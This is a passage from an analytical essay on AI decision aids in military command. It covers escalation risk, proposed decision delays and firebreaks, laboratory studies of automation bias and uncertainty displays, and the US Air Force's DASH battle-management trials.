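*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, disputes that AI has a special effect on escalation. It argues that governments respond to the choice of target, the damage and the casualties, whether or not a weapon uses AI. Participants in the Council's workshop considered a mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred to respond with diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by kinetic strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons. They regarded a nuclear burst to disable the drones' electronics as politically unacceptable.

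The ranking suggests that AI-enabled drones would not by themselves push NATO towards nuclear weapons. It can't show whether participants would have reacted differently to the same attack by human pilots. But according to the report, the speed and opacity of AI do leave more room for misperception and miscalculation. A government may judge the sinking of a ship by the number of dead, as the Atlantic Council expects, but automation makes an accidental sinking more likely.

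The danger also depends on how a country keeps its nuclear forces. SIPRI considers it greater for Russia and the United States, which can launch within minutes of a warning, than for China and India, which usually store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. China and India have also pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. Ford calls China's pledge non-credible, citing 2004 guidance that contemplated nuclear coercion if China were losing a conventional war. But even if a pledge is not credible, stored warheads take time to prepare, which gives leaders a chance to discover an error.

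### Minimum decision times

In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack. Commanders could waive it for operational reasons, and it would not apply to systems that intercept incoming rockets and shells.

ARI takes the lower end of its range from studies of drivers who resume control of automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal understanding of the situation, and they kept improving with up to about seven seconds. For the upper end, ARI cites research in which position updates delayed by around ten seconds made it harder for soldiers to tell friend from foe. That research is weak support for a limit on deliberation because it concerns old data, whereas an officer can spend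 ten seconds studying fresh data. A driver who looks up at the road also has an easier task than an officer who must question a computer's label. ARI acknowledges that a Patriot operator who shot down a friendly aircraft in 2003 had less than ten seconds, and that five seconds would not have fixed the problem.

In the example of the two patrol ships, a five-second minimum on both sides would cut the number of responses in five minutes from 300 to 60, which is still far too many if each is stronger than the last. The delay helps only if someone uses it to refuse the next response. A five-second pause was enough in the 2010 crash because the exchange stopped every trader in that contract, while a national law would slow only one side.

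### Automated stops and hotlines

An automated stop blocks certain actions until a person gives a new order. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wants nuclear-armed states to discuss "firebreaks" in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Such a stop could break a chain of responses more reliably than a short delay, if its designers know which actions to block.

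Many targets serve both conventional and nuclear forces, which makes this difficult. SIPRI cites US early-warning satellites, which detect both nuclear and conventional attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher, which can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. Ford worries more about this overlap than about AI in nuclear command. Software designed to win a conventional war as quickly as possible might select a headquarters that also controls nuclear weapons, and the victim might conclude that a nuclear attack had begun. A stop would require a list of such targets, and the opponent has good reason to keep some of them secret.

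Some proposals would base the stops on the machine's confidence. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) suggests that forces could act at once on high-confidence identifications, send medium-confidence ones to a person and collect more data on the rest. She reports that NATO members currently apply different thresholds, so allies with the same data may act at different times. A common rule would reduce this problem, but confidence alone is a poor guide to escalation. The threshold for acting also depends on the harm a mistake would cause, so 95 per cent confidence may justify jamming a drone but not bombing a headquarters. RSIS suggests asking whether a response is visible, whether leaders can reverse it, whether it creates commitments and whether it narrows later options. A force using these questions could raise its internal alert quickly but would need a slower decision before moving ships.

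Governments would struggle to verify an agreement on any of these rules. Schelling noted that an inspector can observe radars but not how long a government will wait to be sure. An inspector would have the same problem with a delay written in software. A country may still gain from adopting a stop even if its opponent does not, because the stop reduces the country's own mistakes. To reassure the opponent, the country needs something the opponent can see, such as warheads stored away from their missiles.

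Hotlines work on a longer timescale. Isegoria's *Don’t speak directly at him, but speak seriously to some serious audience* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Schelling described the first link between Washington and Moscow as a leased transatlantic cable with teletype machines at both ends. SIPRI recommends military hotlines and notification arrangements for the risks from AI. No call could interrupt an exchange that lasts ten seconds, but a government could call afterwards to explain that its ship had fired in error. An aggressor might offer the same excuse, so the explanation would be more convincing if the government also withdrew the ship.

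### Whether delay favours a faster opponent

The usual objection to all these delays is that a slower force will lose to a faster one. ARI concedes that its five-second rule would put the United States at a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that attack at machine speed.

The objection is correct when a system must intercept incoming weapons. A tank's protection system has milliseconds to stop a rocket, and a compulsory delay would let the rocket hit. The objection is also strong in a battle already under way, when two forces are within range of each other and the first accurate shot may decide the outcome.

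It is much weaker for actions that will be just as effective an hour later, such as bombing a fixed headquarters, moving a fleet in peacetime or retaliating from a submarine that the enemy can't find. These actions are also more likely to widen a conflict than intercepting a rocket. Before any fighting starts, outpacing the opponent may even be harmful. A commander in battle wants the enemy to be confused and slow to react, but a government trying to avoid war needs its opponent to understand what is happening and have time to back down.

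Mobile missiles and aircraft on the ground are harder cases, because during a delay the attacker may lose its target or the defender its weapon. Armed forces can reduce the pressure to use these weapons quickly by dispersing or sheltering them, though the money this takes could otherwise pay for better warning. AI may worsen the problem by helping attackers find hidden launchers. SIPRI expects the large and varied nuclear arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term, but considers smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, more vulnerable. If their governments come to doubt that their weapons would survive a first strike, the objection to delay will also apply to nuclear retaliation.

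## Laboratory experiments on fast advice that is sometimes wrong

The arithmetic of alarms and Schelling's games both assume that a decision-maker gives each report the weight it deserves. Psychologists have tested this assumption by giving volunteers a simulated task and a computer aid designed to be wrong on some trials. They compare the volunteers' decisions when the aid is right, when it is wrong and, in some experiments, when there is no aid.

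### Choosing a target with four kinds of help

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested 18 people on a simulated battlefield. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes the experiment. The screen showed a map with enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. Participants had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it.

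One aid provided information automation, listing possible pairings of friendly and enemy units with facts such as the distance between them, but recommending none. The other three provided decision automation. One ranked every pairing, one showed the top three, and one showed only the best. The recommendations were right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time.

When the aids were right, participants chose more accurately, especially with the aid that gave a single answer. Reliable decision automation also shortened decision times by a statistically significant, though not necessarily large, amount. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell drastically with all three decision aids but not with the information aid. This difference was largest at 80 per cent reliability and smaller at 60 per cent.

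A wrong first choice misled people even when the full ranking kept every option on the screen. A threat list on a warship might mislead the crew in the same way, although the crew still chooses the weapon.

Participants used the time they saved to act sooner, though they could have used it to check the recommendation. The drop in accuracy suggests that they checked too little to catch its errors.

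A decision aid can still be the better choice on average. Suppose people with an information aid choose correctly 85 per cent of the time, while people with a decision aid choose correctly 95 per cent of the time when the aid is right and 50 per cent when it is wrong. If the decision aid is right 80 per cent of the time, its users' overall accuracy is 86 per cent. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, their accuracy rises to 90.5 per cent. These invented figures treat all mistakes as equally harmful. A force might reasonably prefer the information aid if the extra mistakes under wrong advice included attacks on its own troops.

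Parasuraman and colleagues recommend extensive automation for gathering and analysing information, but only moderate automation for making decisions unless the system is perfectly reliable. They argue that a person given only information still has to judge the value of each option, whereas a recommendation includes that judgement and can hide the data behind it. People may also stop looking for options the machine has not listed.

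They describe the US Army's THAAD missile defence system as highly automated up to the choice of action, with a person in control of carrying it out. That person can stop a wrong shot only if they doubt the recommendation, and participants in the battlefield experiment often did not doubt the advice they were given.

### Facts, conclusions and recommendations

An earlier experiment by Crocoll and Coury (1990) found a similar difference in an air defence task. Participants had to identify and engage aircraft using an imperfect aid that gave them either facts about the target or a recommended identification. Wrong advice harmed their performance more when it was a recommended identification.

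These results seem to support letting machines find and analyse information while people make the decisions, but researchers disagree about where information automation ends and decision automation begins. Parasuraman and colleagues count Crocoll and Coury's recommended identification as decision automation. By the definition used so far, the label "hostile" on a warship would be information automation, because the crew still chooses what to do. Yet a crew could accept a wrong label as readily as Crocoll and Coury's participants accepted a wrong identification.

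Other experiments suggest that a machine's diagnosis can mislead people even when the machine recommends no action. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft. One aid identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and another also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right. When either was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. Errors did more harm when the aid also recommended a response.

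Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested the distinction with 56 engineering students. The students supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule, in which nine kinds of fault could occur. One automated aid diagnosed the fault, a second also listed the necessary repairs, and a third carried them out once the student agreed. Students could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings, each of which stayed on the screen for ten seconds.

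Manzey and colleagues found automation bias regardless of how much the aid did, although they had expected more of it with the more automated aids. Students who had used the most automated aid also had more difficulty when they had to do the work themselves.

The results may differ from those of the battlefield experiment because Rovira and colleagues' least automated aid gave facts without an answer, while even the simplest aid in the capsule experiment gave a diagnosis. Whether a machine gives a conclusion may therefore matter more than whether it recommends an action. The two tasks also differed in other ways, so this explanation is untested. If it is correct, designers cannot make a display safe by removing the weapon recommendation but leaving the word "hostile".

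More automation can occasionally make people more careful. In an earlier capsule experiment, Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that recommended repairs with one that carried them out unless the participant vetoed them within a fixed time. Participants with the second aid, which resembles a weapon with a human "on the loop", spent longer checking its diagnosis. However, Manzey and colleagues caution that the two groups faced different time pressure and that participants improved strongly with practice. A person who must watch for hours before first needing to veto an action may also lose the habit of checking.

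### How people come to follow wrong advice

Automation bias can cause omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice. Most of the experiments described here measure commission errors, because a researcher can plant a wrong answer and see who accepts it.

The capsule simulation also let researchers record which readings participants opened before they accepted a diagnosis. In one earlier study 21 per cent of participants followed a planted wrong diagnosis, and in another 75 per cent did. Most of those who followed it had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. Only a minority of the participants who did open them all followed the wrong diagnosis.

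A faster assessment could therefore prevent many errors if people used the saved time for a full check. But Manzey and colleagues conclude from their second experiment that checking less is only one of three ways automation bias causes errors. In the other two, people see contradictory information and dismiss it, or look at a reading without taking it in. Extra time may not help in either case, because these people have already opened the right reading.

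In a 2004 paper on time-critical decision aids, the engineer Mary Cummings argued that people tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer offers a plausible solution, and that time pressure makes this worse. Faster assessment may relieve that pressure, but only if commanders do not shorten the deadline to match.

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. In the capsule studies, however, participants who had already seen the aid fail were more likely to check its diagnoses, so training and instructions may still reduce the bias.

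### Why rare errors are harder to catch

An aid that is usually right gives its user fewer reasons to check it. Suppose a check always reveals an error, an aid is right in a proportion r of cases, and its user checks a proportion c of its answers, chosen without regard to whether they are right. The proportion of answers that are wrong and go unnoticed is then

(1 − r) × (1 − c).

If the aid is right 80 per cent of the time and the user checks 98 per cent of its answers, 0.4 per cent of all answers are unnoticed errors. If a new aid is right 99 per cent of the time but the user checks only 5 per cent of its answers, the figure more than doubles, to 0.95 per cent. To miss no more errors than before, the user would have to check at least 60 per cent of the new aid's answers, even though 99 checks in 100 would find nothing wrong.

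Real users do not adjust their checking this precisely, and many would check less than 98 per cent of an unreliable aid's answers. A more reliable aid can therefore reduce the total number of errors while making each remaining error more likely to go unnoticed. Rovira and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since wrong advice did more damage at 80 per cent reliability than at 60. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

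Checking an aid's advice less often can be sensible. If an unnoticed error is 50 times as bad as the effort of a check, checking is worthwhile only when the aid is wrong more than 2 per cent of the time. Checking less becomes dangerous when errors become more harmful but the user doesn't check more often. An operator who has learned to trust a system on routine patrols may check it just as rarely in a crisis, when one mistaken shot could start a war.

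Accuracy on routine cases can also mislead an operator about alarms. In the earlier example with one attacker among 10,000 contacts, the system classifies about 99 per cent of contacts correctly, yet only about 1 per cent of its alarms are real. An operator who assumes that an alarm is 99 per cent likely to be real will therefore vastly overestimate the danger. After dozens of false alarms, an operator may instead ignore a real one, as Axelsson expected computer security officers to do.

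Operators of a highly reliable system have few chances to learn how it fails. If the system makes one error in 1,000 assessments, an operator who handles 20 assessments per shift will encounter an error once every 50 shifts on average. Manzey and colleagues found that a failure affected people's behaviour more strongly than a run of correct advice. Trainers could therefore plant errors in exercises so that operators do not meet their first one in combat. It is unclear how long the caution this teaches would last through months of correct advice.

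Parasuraman and colleagues also discuss adaptive automation, in which the machine does more or less of the work depending on events or the operator's condition. Handing some tasks back to operators could keep them in practice and aware of the situation. Critics have objected that adaptive automation makes the system less predictable, which is a serious disadvantage for a crew that must know at once whether it or the machine is responsible for a target.

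### West Point cadets and the general public

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) conducted a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice and could change their answer. Automation bias was greatest among people who knew a little about AI and lower among those who knew the most.

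In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant classified ten aircraft, with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. The advice supposedly came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and participants learned whether this source had "undergone extensive testing" or was still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

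They measured automation bias only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see every feature they needed.

| | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy in untimed practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and knowledge of it. On both measures, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a source described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, while the young civilians treated the two almost alike. A simple statement about confidence thus influenced the cadets, even though sources described as well tested were wrong as often as the others.

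Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may explain the cadets' results. Cadets did know more about AI, but in the statistical model neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The academy may instead attract or select more careful people. Cadets also took the survey three years after the other group, all in one country, and received a small amount of course credit. The study is therefore stronger evidence of a difference between the groups than of the value of any particular training programme.

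Kahn and colleagues also report that participants in both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and they call this algorithm aversion. The figure is probably too high. The 702 civilians had five easier rounds each, and about 45 per cent of rounds included AI advice, so there were about 1,580 trials with advice. The analysis covers 1,592, so it seems to include trials where the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. A participant who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

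The same problem would not explain why the cadets did better when the advice was wrong. Wrong advice can mislead only a person whose first answer was right. The cadets were more accurate in practice, so they probably had more opportunities to be misled, yet they changed to the wrong answer less often.

About half of the advice in this experiment was wrong, so the experiment cannot show how cadets would respond to a system that had been right hundreds of times in a row. It also could not measure omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer.

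### From the laboratory to a command post

Participants in these experiments had little at stake. The engineering students received €70, and the cadets earned 0.1 per cent of the points in a course. An officer responsible for lives might check more carefully, but might be more afraid of overruling a machine that turned out to be right. The Patriot operator in the 2003 shootdown had about as little time as a cadet, but had to consider that a real missile could kill people nearby.

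The small samples also make the estimates imprecise. An experiment with eighteen people can detect a large difference between two displays, but it gives only a rough estimate of the size of that difference among trained crews. Even the adjusted rate for cadets, 8.3 per cent, has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

Most of the aids tested predate modern machine learning. They gave short lists, diagnoses or instructions. Some current systems can also explain their advice fluently, which might expose a mistake or make it more convincing. The West Point experiment is recent, but its "AI" was only a label on advice that the researchers had set in advance. It measured how people respond to the idea of an algorithm and could not show what errors a real one would make.

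None of these tasks included an opponent who could learn from the system's mistakes. The experimenters scattered errors among the trials, but an enemy who discovered what fooled a system could save the trick until an error would do the most damage. By then the operators would have seen mostly correct answers, so they would have little reason to check the wrong one.

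## Laboratory experiments on showing uncertainty to operators

People who use a reliable aid tend to check too few of its answers to catch the rare mistake. They could catch more mistakes with fewer checks if they knew which answers were doubtful. An uncertainty-aware display shows the system's confidence in its answer, the reasons for that confidence, and other possible readings of the data. A crew with such a display could act at once on clear cases and spend the time saved on the rest. This works only if the confidence figures are accurate and people can make good use of them within seconds.

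### What "80 per cent hostile" should mean

A system's confidence is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. About 80 of every 100 contacts it labels "80 per cent hostile" should be hostile. If only 60 are, the system is overconfident, and a crew that believes the figure will fire too readily.

A label without a probability doesn't show how close the classification was. Suppose the software gives a contact a 51 per cent chance of being a warplane and a 49 per cent chance of being an airliner. A screen that shows only the more likely classification will display "hostile", just as it would at 99 per cent. The captain in the earlier example, whose threshold for firing at a possible airliner was 50 per cent, would have a strong reason to check at 51 per cent.

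Even a calibrated figure can mislead if it averages over different kinds of contact. Suppose that, of 100 contacts labelled "80 per cent hostile", 60 are fast jets and 40 are slow aircraft. If 57 of the jets and 23 of the slow aircraft are hostile, the label is correct overall, but the hostile share is 95 per cent for the jets and about 58 per cent for the slow aircraft. A separate figure for each type would be more useful to the crew.

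A displayed probability can also become wrong when the base rate changes. In an exercise where half of all contacts are hostile, a sensor reading that multiplies the odds of hostility by four justifies a figure of 80 per cent. On a peacetime patrol where one contact in 100 is hostile, the same reading justifies only about 4 per cent. Software that still showed 80 per cent would greatly overstate the probability, even though its sensors worked as well as before. Its owners therefore need to check its calibration before use and whenever the setting changes.

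Calibration alone isn't enough either. A system that gave every contact the same probability, equal to the base rate, would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which contacts are threats.

### Drawing doubt on a screen

Designers can show uncertainty with numbers, words or the look of a symbol. In one missile-defence game, 24 players had between 5 and 20 seconds to decide whether an object was a missile or a harmless bird or plane. One display showed an icon of the object's most likely identity, which faded as that identification became less certain. Another used fading to show the probability that the object was a missile. An object with a 55 per cent chance of being a bird and a 45 per cent chance of being a missile would appear as a faint bird on the first display and a half-faded missile on the second. A hurried player who sees the faint bird may not consider that the object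 could be a missile.

The choice between words, numbers and pictures may matter less than how finely the display divides the range of probabilities. A series of experiments compared blurred and coloured icons, phrases, numbers and combinations of them, and found few differences in performance, but people did better when the display used finer steps. Words also depend on people agreeing on what they mean, and intelligence analysts in another experiment did not fully follow the existing definitions of probability terms.

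Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises Canadian research on aids that help soldiers tell friend from foe. The simulated aid was a rifle-mounted device that sends a signal, which a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers. Across three experiments, people used the aid according to how much they trusted it, but their trust did not necessarily match its reliability. In the third, the display showed the aid's reliability. People distinguished targets better when the graphic visibly degraded as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when a single symbol combined identity and reliability than when the two appeared separately. A combined symbol may help because a soldier can't easily read the identification without also seeing how reliable it is.

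### Soldiers with a live threat gauge

A later American experiment gave soldiers a probability that changed as they watched. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested 36 active-duty soldiers in virtual reality and analysed the results of 29. A figure walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away, wearing a uniform with friendly camouflage, enemy camouflage or a mixture of the two. The soldier had to decide which side the figure belonged to while also watching nearby windows for civilians.

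In an experiment by Gardony and colleagues, soldiers saw a box around every target. In some rounds the box was the only aid, and in others they also saw a bar or a row of ten dots that filled up as the estimated probability of an enemy rose. The researchers expected the dots to work best because earlier research had found that people understand "8 out of 10" better than a percentage.

Neither gauge clearly reduced errors overall, but the gauges changed how cautious the soldiers were about distant targets. The table gives the share of wrong answers for targets whose camouflage was entirely friendly or entirely enemy.

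| Target and display | Wrong when the soldier answered "enemy" | Wrong when the soldier answered "friendly" |
|---|---|---|
| Near, box only | 10% | 34% |
| Near, dots | 5% | 28% |
| Far, box only | 18% | 38% |
| Far, dots | 33% | 37% |

With only the box, soldiers were reluctant to call a target an enemy, which Gardony and colleagues attribute to training against friendly fire. When they did call one an enemy, they were usually right. With the dots, this caution disappeared for distant targets, and the share of "enemy" answers that were wrong rose from 18 to 33 per cent. The increase is uncertain because the 95 per cent intervals (6 to 34 and 20 to 47) overlap. The results for the bar suggest a similar change, but one of the averages lies outside its own interval, so they are best disregarded.

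Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trust the gauge more when they can't see well. That would be sensible if the gauge were better than their eyes at long range, but the simulated gauge was least accurate at the start and improved as the target approached. The soldiers answered after 3.3 seconds on average, in which time a brisk walker covers about six metres. Many of them therefore probably relied on the gauge when it was least accurate, even though it was designed to show that its estimate was still uncertain.

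### When the stated reliability is false

A false reliability figure can do more harm than a true one does good. US Army researchers and university colleagues had 28 pairs of students hunt for targets on a map. In each pair, one student read intelligence reports and the other moved the units. The reports came from two sources, one right 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Wrong reports were always one square off.

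Pairs who saw the true reliability of each source took 11.2 seconds on average to capture a target. They took 13.2 seconds without any reliability figures and 17.0 seconds with the two figures swapped. The swapped figures made a statistically significant difference, but the gain from true figures was too small to distinguish from chance. Pairs without figures may have worked out for themselves which source to believe. Swapping 90 and 10 per cent is an extreme error, and a military system is more likely to show 90 per cent when the true figure is 70.

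Training may not remove this danger, because the West Point cadets gave weight to claims of testing that were unrelated to accuracy. Kahn and colleagues point out that current AI errors are often plausible falsehoods instead of obvious failures. An operator who sees a high figure beside a plausible answer has little reason to doubt either.

### Reasons and raw data

A display can also show why the system reached its answer. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues had participants supervise a simulated convoy of three vehicles. A program called RoboLeader suggested route changes, some of them wrong. When participants had information only about their current route, seeing the program's reasons made them less likely to accept its suggestions uncritically. But when the researchers added information that made the choice more ambiguous, uncritical acceptance increased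 again.

In a second experiment, participants also had information about the suggested route. The program's reasons now had little effect, and the ambiguous additions appeared to make participants perform worse and decide faster, although people usually expect uncertainty to slow decisions. Some participants may have stopped weighing the evidence and followed the program.

More raw data did not help hurried people in another US Army experiment, either. Twenty-four civilian employees hunted for targets using one, five or nine reports about each, and half the reports were wrong by one square. The average capture time was 19.1 seconds with one report and 21.1 with five or nine, but the difference was not significant. A program that combined the same reports perfectly was much faster with more of them. The additional reports were therefore useful, but people could not combine them in the time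 they had.

In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues asked 56 people wearing augmented-reality headsets to find one object among 48 in a room. Some saw an arrow pointing to the object, some a small map and some a picture of the object. For half the participants, the cue was wrong on 17 per cent of trials. The arrow and the map were more effective overall than the picture, but people were more likely to follow the most effective cue blindly when it was wrong.

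In an earlier experiment with perfect cues, the arrow saved five seconds and the picture only one, but both improved accuracy by about the same amount. The picture stayed in view, so people could compare it with what they had found. A military display could keep an aircraft's altitude and transponder signal beside its label for the same purpose. Operators might still not use this information, since the crew of the Vincennes also had correct data about the airliner they shot down.

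Explanations may also help people who trust a machine too little. In *AI for Military Support*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) quotes the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, which reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of an AI targeting aid. The researchers found strong evidence that participants rejected the aid's advice too readily, especially when an attack could cause high collateral damage, and that explanations reduced this aversion.

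People who are more reluctant to attack when more civilians are at risk are not necessarily biased, since a mistake would do more harm. An explanation improves the decision only if it makes people more willing to accept right advice without making them equally willing to accept wrong advice.

### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm sounds when a single threshold is crossed. A graded alarm has at least two thresholds, so it can distinguish a "possible" attack from a "likely" one. Suppose a system watches a million contacts, of which 100 are attackers. As in the earlier example, it flags 99 per cent of attackers and 1 per cent of harmless contacts. Its designers add a stricter threshold that 70 per cent of attackers and one in 10,000 harmless contacts cross.

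| Alarm | Number of alarms | Real attackers | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 10,098 | 99 | 1% |
| Graded: "likely" | 170 | 70 | 41% |
| Graded: "possible" | 9,928 | 29 | 0.3% |

With the same sensors, the crew can now investigate 170 alarms first instead of treating all 10,098 alike. It can also match its response to the grade, making a radio call for a "possible" attack and preparing to fire for a "likely" one. Even a "likely" alarm would not justify shooting at something that might be an airliner, because 41 per cent is below the captain's threshold of 50 per cent.

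Experiments with ordinary alarms have found that false alarms make people less willing to act on an alarm and less willing to trust that all is well when none sounds. Grading alarms could limit this damage if operators learn to judge the two grades separately. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, provide some evidence that people respond to stated confidence. They gave 41 people advice from an imperfect aid that claimed 25, 50 or 75 per cent confidence and was described as either an expert or a novice. Participants complied more readily with the highly confident expert. Both an aid's stated confidence and its reputation may therefore influence people, which is a problem if the reputation is undeserved.

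The main risk of a graded alarm is that operators will stop looking at the lower grade. About 99.7% of "possible" alarms are false, but the others include 29 attackers. A crew that ignored all "possible" alarms would do no better than one with only the strict threshold.

### The cost in time

These experiments give little indication of how long people need to use an uncertainty display. Gardony and colleagues could not compare response times because a programming fault delayed the distant targets by about a second. True reliability figures did not slow the student pairs, and ambiguous information seemed to hurry the convoy supervisors. In a search for rare targets, two kinds of decision aid made people better at telling targets from other objects, but not faster.

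Even a short delay can matter when alerts queue. In the earlier example, where an officer receives ten alerts an hour, each alert waits 25 minutes on average. A more detailed display that adds 30 seconds to each alert would raise the average wait to about an hour, while one that saves 30 seconds per alert by helping the officer settle clear cases sooner would cut it to under 14 minutes. A trial that timed only single decisions would miss most of this effect.

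Some systems leave operators no time to read a probability. Rapier takes six seconds from detection to launch, so a crew has to decide in advance what confidence level the system must reach before it fires. The confidence figure is still useful for setting that threshold.

### Features with and without experimental support

The argument for showing reliability by type of contact is based mostly on arithmetic. The Canadian results support showing reliability in the identification symbol, but none of these experiments compared one overall figure with separate figures for, say, jets and slow aircraft.

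Access to selected raw data has better support, which comes from the information aid in the battlefield experiment. But the hunt with up to nine reports suggests that more data will not help people who have no time to combine them. Too much choice can also make performance worse. In an experiment on whether to salt roads before a possible frost, people who could request any kind of information about the forecast's uncertainty did worse than people who received only one kind or none.

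Showing operators alternative readings is still only a recommendation, and in the battlefield experiment, showing people the full ranking did not protect them from a wrong first choice. Showing "warplane" and "airliner" side by side, with the evidence for each, might work better than ranking them, but this needs to be tested with trained crews working to a deadline.

Operators may also need practice before any such display helps them. Practice with pictures of uncertainty has improved people's decisions in abstract tasks, sometimes even when the picture was of a different kind from the one they had practiced with. Without practice, operators may misread the display or disregard it. Australian researchers found that people deciding whether to shoot in simulated situations did not necessarily consider the information from an AI aid.

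## Military trials and field measurements of speed

Since 2025 the US Air Force has been testing decision aids with working battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an air battle. It calls these trials the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each trial, software developers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools alongside the crews, and the organisers compare the crews' work with and without the tools.

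The trials' organisers belong to the team behind the Advanced Battle Management System, the Air Force's programme for connecting sensors, commanders and weapons. That team wants the software and also leads its evaluation, though Air Force researchers collect data and a training squadron helps run the trials. The published figures come from press releases and officers' remarks to reporters.

### Three trials in 2025

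| Trial | Task | People alone | Software, or people with software | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | List possible actions against an object | No time published | Seven times faster on average | "On par" with people |
| DASH-2 | Match weapons to targets | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about 8 seconds | Officially "on par", but a general said some plans were not viable |
| DASH-3 | Plan a whole operation | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 48% of human plans viable, 97% for the best tool |

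*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) gives the official account of DASH-1. American and Canadian battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual equipment, then through similar scenarios with prototypes from five teams of developers. Because the prototypes always came second, practice may explain some, but hardly all, of the seven-fold gain in speed.

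The software also produced three times as many valid solutions as people did alone. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the organising team, described its errors as "on par with human error", which could mean the same number of errors or the same error rate. If he meant the rate, the software also produced about three times as many wrong answers.

DASH-2 appears to show a much bigger gain, but its size depends on the measure used. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software produced plans at 400 times the human rate. The wait for a set of options, however, was 120 times shorter. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, far more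 than a crew could read.

The same release describes the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. But Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the organising team, told reporters that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud cover.

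Both accounts can be true, since people also make plans that would fail. But even if people and machines make errors at the same rate, their errors may not be equally easy to catch. For example, the infrared plan would look sound to anyone who didn't think to check the weather.

Checking the software's plans would also use up some of the time saved. A crew that checked all ten would lose the whole saving if each check took more than about 95 seconds. If it checked only three, it could spend more than five minutes on each before the saving was gone. One DASH-2 tool gave valid recommendations 70 per cent of the time, although the Air Force believes that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90.

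### Why people did badly in DASH-3

DASH-3 is the only one of the three trials in which the Air Force reported that software made clearly fewer errors than people. The official account, on the military news service DVIDS, compares the best tool with typical human performance but omits the average for all the tools and the best crew's score.

Picking the best tool after seeing the results can exaggerate its quality, especially if each tool produced only a few plans. If seven equally good tools each produced 20 plans, and each plan had an 80 per cent chance of being viable, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one tool would score 95 per cent or more by luck. Luck would not explain the whole gap between 97 and 48 per cent, but the winning tool's true figure could be below 97 per cent.

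The human score may also be unusually low. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, by then the team's director, said he had deliberately put the crews under stress and given them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Most participants knew air operations best, and one had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare.

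People and software started with the same 20 or so pages of documents, including tables of weapons and their chances of success. People forgot or misremembered some of this material under pressure. The company with the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software. The time of under a minute appears to cover only generating plans, not this preparation. In a war, staff might have to repeat the preparation whenever the guidance changed.

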